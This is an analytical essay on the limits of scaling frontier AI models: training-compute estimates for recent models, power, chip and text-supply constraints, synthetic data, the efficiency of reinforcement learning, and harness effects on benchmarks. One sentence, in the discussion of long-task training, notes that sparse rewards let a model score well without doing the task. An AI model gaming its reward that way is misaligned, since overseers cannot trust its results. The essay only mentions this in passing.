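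OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. To continue the old pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run of that size would have used at least 200,000 of those GPUs for months.

GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning was a better investment than pre-training in 2025, but weak evidence about how much a larger pre-training run would help. Reinforcement learning's advantage was also temporary, because it would not stay a small part of the budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to keep growing rapidly for little more than another year. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, likewise wrote that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

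xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (including reinforcement learning), 25 times as much as GPT-4, yet Transformer reports that it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to use brute force where its competitors had better algorithms. This is plausible, because Mertens and colleagues found differences of up to 61× in how efficiently developers use compute, which could easily cancel out the advantage of a much larger training run. Grok 4 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic would gain as little from the same amount of compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that more compute for initial training still improves models.

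### What developers have disclosed about the 2026 models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published training compute figures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Epoch AI's prediction that "GPT-6" would use more compute than GPT-4.5 was therefore probably right. But OpenAI president Greg Brockman would not say how large the model is or whether the company had pre-trained it from scratch (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (*GPT-6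 Astra*), so outsiders can't tell how much of the run was pre-training.

The number of GPUs allows a rough estimate of the compute used. Nvidia's chief executive describes the hardware as Grace Blackwell, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). (The article also mentions 100,000 "server racks", but a rack holds 72 GPUs, so that many would have about 35 times the capacity Epoch AI gives for the whole site in May 2026.) Each of these GPUs has about 2.5 times the computing power of Nvidia's older H100, the usual unit for comparing sites. If OpenAI ran 100,000 of them for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, the run took about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the compute used for Grok 4.

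Much less is known about Anthropic's models. According to their system card, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model, so they do not represent separate pre-training runs. The high price of the earlier Mythos Preview suggests a larger model, but Anthropic may also have charged more because chips were scarce and no competitor had an equivalent. Some blogs give a figure of 10 trillion parameters without citing a source.

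If the largest training runs had kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Astra falls well short of that, based on the calculation above. Either some developer has completed a much larger run than Astra's without disclosing its size, or the trend has slowed.

### A hundred days at a one-gigawatt site

Analysts estimate the compute of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can do per second, the length of the run in seconds and the utilisation, which is the fraction of the chips' full speed reached in practice. Leaked figures suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would do 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation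 of about a third.

In a data centre with one gigawatt of power, GPUs use about 40% of it, by Epoch AI's estimate. The rest goes to cooling, networking and the other parts of the servers. A Blackwell GPU draws roughly a kilowatt, so the site can hold about 400,000. Each does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) gives

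400,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about 170 times the training compute of GPT-4 and seven times that of Grok 4. Real sites with similar power differ in compute because they contain different chips. The table applies the same assumptions to four of these sites, using capacities from Epoch AI, and treats Astra as a hundred-day run.

| Run | Capacity in H100s | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Relative to Grok 4 |
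|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 0.04 |
| Grok 4 | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | 25 | 1 |
| Astra's 100,000 GPUs | 250,000 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 43 | 1.7 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 700,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 120 | 5 |
| Stargate Abilene (for OpenAI), as planned for November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 170 | 7 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1,500,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 260 | 10 |
| Hyperion (Meta), as planned for January 2028 | 3,700,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 640 | 26 |

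These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for most of V3, doubles the chips' top speed. But reinforcement learning usually achieves a smaller share of that speed than pre-training does, and a developer would rarely give a whole site to one run.

If each tenfold increase adds nine index points, a run seven times the size of Grok 4's would add nearly eight, equal to between six and seven months of progress at the recent pace. People would notice that gain, but a lasting increase in the rate of progress would require further steps of similar size, which several limits make difficult.

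### Power, chips and money

Power limits where and when companies can build more than it limits the size of a training run. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a one-gigawatt run uses a few per cent of the total. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, longer than connecting chips a company already owns. Nearly any site that can host a run in early 2028 must therefore already be under construction.

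The known plans imply slower growth. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the capacity of the largest single site doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3× a year, by Epoch AI's count. Hyperion, the largest site expected by January 2028, will have about 2.5 times the capacity that Colossus 2 had in November 2026, which works out to 2.2× a year. Developers could instead train one model across several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

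Chip production is also growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If the largest run grows 5× a year, its share of new chips doubles annually. That can continue for a while, since Broadcom shipped enough of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 to match two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is enough for two of the one-gigawatt sites calculated above. For now, the stronger constraint is competition from paying customers, because demand for answers from AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that sets aside a million H100s for a hundred days of training gives up the revenue those chips would have earned from customers.

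Chipmakers can't easily produce more AI chips, partly because of memory. A processor needs a model's parameters nearby, so manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory next to it in the same package. According to Epoch AI, this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor limited production in 2025, but the supply of processors did not. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Redwood Research expects processor supply to become a limit too, perhaps around 2029, because AI chips already used about 15% of the relevant factory capacity in 2025 and a few more doublings would use it up.

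Money is not yet the limit for a single run. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. If that cost is spread over five years, a hundred days of use comes to $1.9 billion before electricity and staff. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so such a run would take about 4% of its budget. Companies use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. But if the cost of a run grows 3.5× a year, a $1.9 billion run becomes a $23 billion run in two years. In June 2026 the five largest US data-centre owners were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings than their businesses earned in cash. Further growth at that rate would depend on borrowing or on much higher revenue.

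### How long a run should last

A developer with a fixed number of chips can get more compute by running them longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020 and that longer runs have accounted for about a third of all scaling since 2018. Runs can't keep lengthening like this for much longer, because a long run locks a developer into old chips and methods.

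Suppose that chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^g each year, and a model has to be ready on a certain date. A run of T years must start T years before that date, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(gT). Its effective compute is then proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. If efficiency improves 3× a year and chips improve 1.35× a year for the same price, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, about eight and a half months. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The date depends heavily on how fast methods improve. At 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent best guess for efficiency in all stages of training, the best length falls below five months, and some developers may already have passed it.

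Once training runs stop getting longer, the largest single-site run can grow only as fast as the largest site. At 2.2× to 3.3× growth a year, compute would add three to five index points annually, compared with six at 5× growth. Larger pre-training runs therefore look more likely to produce a single gain of eight or nine points, as developers use the full capacity of the sites they have just built, than a lasting change in the rate of improvement. Scale-dependent improvements or training across many sites could make that forecast too low.

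### The stock of human text

A larger run also needs more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study suggests about 20 training tokens per parameter. If D = 20N, the formula C = 6ND becomes D = √(20C/6), so the one-gigawatt run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would train a model with about 5.4 trillion parameters on about 108 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which has one of the largest disclosed training sets, was trained on 36 trillion.

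In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of how much text exists. They started from about 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web, discounted low-quality text, and allowed for training on the rest several times. This gave the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens, with an interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032.

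The arithmetic above suggests the earlier part of that range. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 5× a year, the text needed grows 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would rise from 108 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in about 15 months. Developers also often train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens for each active parameter. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt run would need about 480 trillion tokens, which is more than the central estimate of the stock.

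The same group's earlier forecast is a reason to treat these dates with caution. In 2022 the group predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. It estimated the stock at no more than 17 trillion words, or about 23 trillion tokens, counting mainly sources such as books, scientific papers, news and encyclopaedias. Qwen3's training set was more than 50% larger than that, although it included synthetic text and text extracted from PDF files. The forecast failed mainly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as the curated sources, so the stock was much larger than the group had thought. Nobody can yet test the 2024 forecast properly, because the period it covers has only just begun and the leading US laboratories don't disclose how much text they use.

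Progress would slow gradually if developers ran out of new text. Assume, as before, that both exponents in the loss formula are 0.3, and that a developer starts from the best split between parameters and text. Ten times the compute then cuts the removable loss by 25% if all the extra compute goes into a larger model trained on the same text, compared with 29% if there is enough new text. For a hundred times the compute, the figures are 37% and 50%. Without new text, the total reduction can never exceed 50%. The first tenfold increase past the limit would therefore reduce loss almost as much as it would with enough text, but the resulting model would be much larger and more expensive to run.

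### Repeated and synthetic text

Developers can also repeat text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how quickly repetition loses its value, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, are worth about as much as

U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

fresh tokens. A developer who wants 100 trillion tokens can pass four times over the best 25 trillion and get the equivalent of 93 trillion. Twenty passes over the best five trillion are worth only about 60 trillion. Stricter filtering is therefore almost free up to about four passes and then becomes steadily more expensive. The largest models in the study had nine billion parameters, so applying the formula to frontier models is an extrapolation.

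Synthetic text can extend the supply of training data further. The simplest method is to have a model rewrite existing pages in other forms, such as an encyclopaedia entry or a set of questions and answers. For Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI split long documents into pieces, had a model rewrite each piece in varied styles, and checked the results against the originals. In a test on factual questions, a model trained once on each of ten different rewritings scored 28.9%, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original text. The rewritings contain no new facts, but the variety seems to help a model learn the facts rather than the wording.

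A second method uses a model to produce new material. A developer gives the model a topic or problem, collects its explanations and solutions, and keeps those that pass a check, such as running the code. The check matters because it supplies information the model didn't already have.

Synthetic text works best when mixed with ordinary web text. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures. With large training sets, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text on its own was no faster than web text, and artificial textbooks on their own gave notably worse results in many subject areas.

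*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), the best-known warning about synthetic data, tested a more extreme case. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on the previous model's output. Each model produced rare words and facts slightly less often than they appeared in its training data, so the next had fewer examples to learn from, and by the ninth generation the output was nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every generation.

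In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed why keeping old data helps. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last. If new data is added to the old instead, the errors introduced in generation i affect only 1/i of the data and contribute 1/i² to the final error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many generations follow. Developers keep their human text and filter what they add to it, which is much closer to the second case.

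Developers can partly make up for a shortage of data by using compute to generate synthetic text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so if the model generating the text is as large as the one being trained, generating each token once adds a third to the compute needed. A larger generating model adds more. Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether the compute behind a large model should count towards the training of a smaller one that learns from its text. If it should, published comparisons understate how much compute the smaller models needed.

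### Images, audio and video

Images and video are the largest untapped source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that images amount to 300 trillion tokens and video to 1,350 trillion, several times the usable stock of text. The speech in videos adds little. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to help train GPT-4. At about 9,000 words an hour, that is some 12 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training set. Video would relieve a shortage of text only if models learned things from the moving pictures that also improved their writing, programming or reasoning. Frontier developers have published little evidence on whether this happens.

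## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gets around the shortage of text because the model writes its own training material by attempting problems. The developer supplies the problems and a program that checks the answers. This method produced the reasoning models behind the faster progress since 2024, so doing more of it is an obvious candidate for the next jump. How far it can go depends on how much a model learns from each attempt and how much of the gain comes from the longer answers that the training makes possible.

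### How a model learns from its own attempts

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical version of the procedure and applies it mainly to mathematics. Each round starts with 48 problems with known answers. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt. If it is still reasoning at the limit, the software interrupts it and makes it answer. A program then compares each answer with the correct one. In the simplest scheme, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

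The size of the correction depends on how each attempt compares with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = reward − average reward for that problem

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of the correct attempts a little more likely and every token of the wrong ones a little less likely. Because the reward applies to the whole attempt, a pointless detour in a correct solution also becomes more likely. It takes many attempts for training to favor the useful steps over the detours.

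When all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Khatri and colleagues leave such problems out of the update, and they permanently drop a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the level of performance that training eventually reached. As a model improves, its developer has to keep finding harder problems that the model can still sometimes solve.

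### One bit for a long attempt

Even a well-chosen problem teaches the model little for the compute it takes. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford quantifies this in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, the model receives a correction after every token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the answer, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 new bits for most of pre-training.

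An attempt that simply passes or fails provides at most one bit, however long it is. The exact amount depends on p, the model's chance of success:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers typical of the first reasoning models, therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pre-training. He guesses that the hardest tasks OpenAI's o3 could manage in 2025, which take a skilled person about an hour and a half, needed around a million tokens. At that length, the maximum yield per token would be three million times less than in pre-training.

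Long attempts also use a lot of compute in absolute terms. Generating a token and learning from it takes about eight operations per active parameter. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, 16 attempts at one task, each a million tokens long, would use about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting the extra compute needed to handle long inputs. A single pass through 700,000 such tasks would use as much compute as V3's pre-training run.

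Ord acknowledges that the ratio of bits doesn't measure how useful the information is. Learning whether a proof works is more useful than learning the exact wording of a careless comment on a website. Developers can also award partial credit, which conveys more than one bit. Reinforcement learning has plainly worked, so models must be able to improve a lot from a small amount of information.

Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning provides enough information to improve a model greatly in one area, but not across the thousands of subjects that pre-training covers, many of which the developer never thought about. DeepMind once had a system that played Go better than any human but couldn't play noughts and crosses. If Ord is right, progress should be fastest in the subjects that developers train on directly. That fits the evidence that progress accelerated in mathematics and programming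 but not on WeirdML, though one exception among four measures is weak support.

### Tasks that a model can repeat

Developers use the term "environment" for a task together with its tools and checker. For programming, an environment might contain a software project with one feature missing, tests for that feature, and an isolated virtual computer on which the model can edit and run the code. The developer can start a thousand identical copies at once and let the model attempt the task from the same starting point in each.

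Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that being able to repeat a task many times matters as much as being able to check the result. His example is computer use, such as ordering a product through a website. A program can easily check whether the order went through, yet models have improved at computer use much more slowly than at coding. A thousand agents cannot practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but this takes a lot of skilled labour. Patel estimates that laboratories already spend billions of dollars on training environments.

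As Patel himself says, computer use has other handicaps. Pre-training includes little good visual material, and video quickly fills a model's context window. Better coding models may also build the copies, which would make this type of environment cheap to produce. His argument is stronger for work that no simulator can reproduce. A company, court case or election campaign may take years to produce an outcome, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to find out what made the difference.

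Laboratories are betting that a model practising on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will pick up general skills, such as recovering from errors, that carry over to work nobody can simulate. Patel doubts that the skills will carry over that far, but his main evidence is a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that models may do worse on inputs much longer than those they trained on. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. If the skills don't carry over, developers will need models that learn from their deployments.

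Longer tasks raise a similar doubt. In mid-2025, AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave the arguments on both sides in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. Labs were then training on answers of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. People were discussing a next step to tasks of 1 million to 100 million tokens, with a reward only at the end, perhaps hours or days later.

The case for reinforcement learning is mostly that simple methods have beaten expectations before. Rewarding only the final answer to a mathematical problem turned out to work better at scale than rewarding each step, which many researchers had thought necessary. Reinforcement learning also suits large, scattered computing resources, because the machines that generate attempts and the machines that update the model need to communicate less often than machines do in pre-training. Developers would have to train the model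 on attempts that an older version had started, since some attempts would finish days after others.

Lambert leaned slightly towards the case against. Reinforcement learning usually needs many tries at similar problems, and the longer and more realistic a task is, the fewer tries a developer can run. Robotics researchers have faced this problem for years, and their best systems do not learn whole tasks from a final reward alone. A very sparse reward also leaves a model more ways to score well without doing the task. Lambert thought products such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web searches, had learned the individual steps through reinforcement learning and relied on prompting to link them.

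Models have since completed jobs that last for days, which weakens any claim that long tasks are out of reach. This doesn't settle Lambert's question, though, because a model that is very reliable at short steps could complete long jobs without having trained on one from start to finish.

### Ord's exchange rate

Ord's more influential argument is about scaling up reinforcement learning. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. One plots the model's score on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong secondary-school students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning. The other plots the score against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a hundredfold increase.

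Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. More reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain. Gaining the same 60 points through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. In general, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by F raises the score about as much as multiplying inference compute by √F.

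Later models seemed to follow the same rule. A chart from the launch of o3 shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grows 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens, close to the predicted factor of √10. GPT-5 then matched o3's scores with about a third as many tokens as o3 used. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, but he infers that increase from the result, so GPT-5 is not an independent test of the rule.

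Reinforcement learning's inefficient use of compute hardly mattered at first because it used so little. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute affects total training compute, if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute. By Ord's rule, each increase brings the same benefit as letting the model reason for about three times as long.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | Growth in total training compute |
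|---|---|
| from 1% to 10% | 1.09× |
| from 10% to 100% | 1.8× |
| from 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× |
| from 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2× |

A chart that xAI showed at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggests that the company had already reached 100%. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one or two more cheap jumps were left.

He also compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. Two older studies suggest that 100 times more training compute, the usual step between generations of GPT, improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. By his rule, matching that improvement with reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase in its compute. For Grok 4, that would require five years of the world's electricity. A tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds about nine points on the ECI, so the same rates imply about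 six points for a tenfold increase in inference compute and three for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning grew 5× a year along with the rest of the budget, it would contribute about two of the 14 points that the frontier has recently gained each year.

### How much comes from longer reasoning

If more reinforcement learning brings so little, something else must explain the large gains of the first reasoning models. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes them mostly to longer answers. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point. He draws a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths to estimate its score with answers as short as the older model's. Any advantage over the older model at that length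 comes from better reasoning per token, and the rest of the gain comes from reasoning for longer.

On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher than the older model at equal answer length, and gained another 28 points with answers up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounts for 82% of the total gain. The share is 63% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 92% on a practice version of AIME. An earlier analysis at Epoch AI attributed only about half the gain to longer reasoning, but it compared the older model with a version of the reasoning model whose answers were still about twice as long.

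The split is more useful for showing who bears the costs than for explaining the gains. The older model could not have made good use of answers 30 times as long, so the 28-point gain on MATH needed both the training and the extra tokens. But the training cost OpenAI or Anthropic very little, while customers pay for longer answers every time they use the model. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and exam scores cannot keep following a straight line as they approach 0% or 100%.

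Ord's exchange rate has a narrow basis too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that it comes from slopes read off a few points, and that the original charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes. Ord found a later version with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold range, but outsiders still don't know what else OpenAI changed between runs. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make o1's reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost. Better methods and more varied tasks have probably made the reinforcement learning slope steeper since.

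### Predictable curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues provide the best public evidence on how much the method matters. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning runs and found that one formula describes them well:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The success rate starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply it improves around that point. On a logarithmic scale the curve is S-shaped, so a developer who measures only the middle will see a straight line like OpenAI's.

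In the largest experiment, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Developers can therefore compare methods by extrapolating from short runs, as they already do in pre-training. Extrapolating matters because some methods that lead with little compute fall behind with more.

Different methods have different ceilings. One cause of the difference was a tiny numerical mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that learns from them. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision removed the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. But in the complete recipe, undoing any single improvement barely changed the ceiling and mostly slowed training. Epoch AI points out that this recipe's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's, the method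 behind DeepSeek-R1, though at far less compute than OpenAI used.

With B near 2, as in some of the team's fits, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times as much compute. This doesn't contradict Ord's figure of 10,000, because the two measure different things. Khatri and colleagues followed one model that practised the same collection of problems repeatedly, and tested it on problems from that collection. Ord's figure covers a separate exam, two generations of models and a much wider range of compute. A developer can reach one ceiling quickly and then progress slowly, because further gains require a higher ceiling.

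Longer attempts and a larger model both raised the performance ceiling. Increasing the length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed the model's early progress but led to better final results. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Bigger pre-training runs may therefore help partly by making later reinforcement learning more effective, in which case comparisons based on GPT-4.5 would be too pessimistic.

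These experiments were still small. They used about as many GPU-hours as the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, which took only 3.75% as much compute as that model's pre-training. Khatri and colleagues studied mathematics and a little programming, and left tasks with many steps and outside tools to future work.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A rising success rate can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt solves the problem within k attempts with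 probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test of two problems, a model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

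Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after. In a separate experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts.

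Lucky guesses could produce the same result, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. The original model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in one set. It also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training had only made the model choose them more often. By contrast, a model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than the original at every k.

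The advantage calculation explains why ordinary reinforcement learning might get stuck. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model fails every attempt at problems just beyond its ability, so those problems provide no signal. It proposes a curriculum that controls the order and difficulty of the tasks. Longer training may also help. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported strategies that the original model did not have.

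Yue and colleagues' result probably holds for the small models and short training runs they tested, but it is a poor guide to frontier models. They themselves suggest that more training and tasks with many rounds of interaction could produce new abilities. Epoch AI thinks this has already happened, since reasoning models complete long METR tasks that earlier models could not have completed with any amount of inference compute.

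The distinction also matters less for long jobs. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step job 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 82% of the time. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore produce a model that does work its predecessor usually failed to finish.

### What inference compute buys

With longer reasoning, a model can try an approach, notice an error and start again. A model can also make many attempts in parallel. This works best when a program can identify a correct answer, because one success in a hundred is useful only if it can be found. Without such a program, the developer can take the most common answer or have another model choose. An agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents.

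The returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are usually logarithmic, so each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the one before. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord warns that a straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore look more impressive than it is, and brute-force repetition can produce a similar line.

The software around a model, often called a harness, can matter more than the amount of reasoning. It passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, shows how large the effect can be. Players receive no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for all companies, the model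 carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
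| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 45 points. Switching to the adapter raised it by about 80 points at low effort and by 36 at maximum effort, where the gain was smallest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. On the games Astra solved in both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, probably because it did not have to work out the same game again from its notes.

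More reasoning also usually lowered the total cost of a run. A model that understands a game sooner probably needs fewer moves, and each move costs money. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The usual assumption that better results require more inference compute therefore holds only for a fixed harness, and even then not for every task.

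The harness does not account for all of Astra's lead. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, which is a very large improvement. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which Astra got in a different harness. Sol's score also depended on its software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled Sol's results.

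### Paying for proofs

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives a clearer idea of what models can do on very hard problems for a given amount of money. It consists of 68 conjectures from the hundreds of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Thomas Bloom chose them as the most interesting and difficult of those still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, which ends if the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours without an accepted proof.

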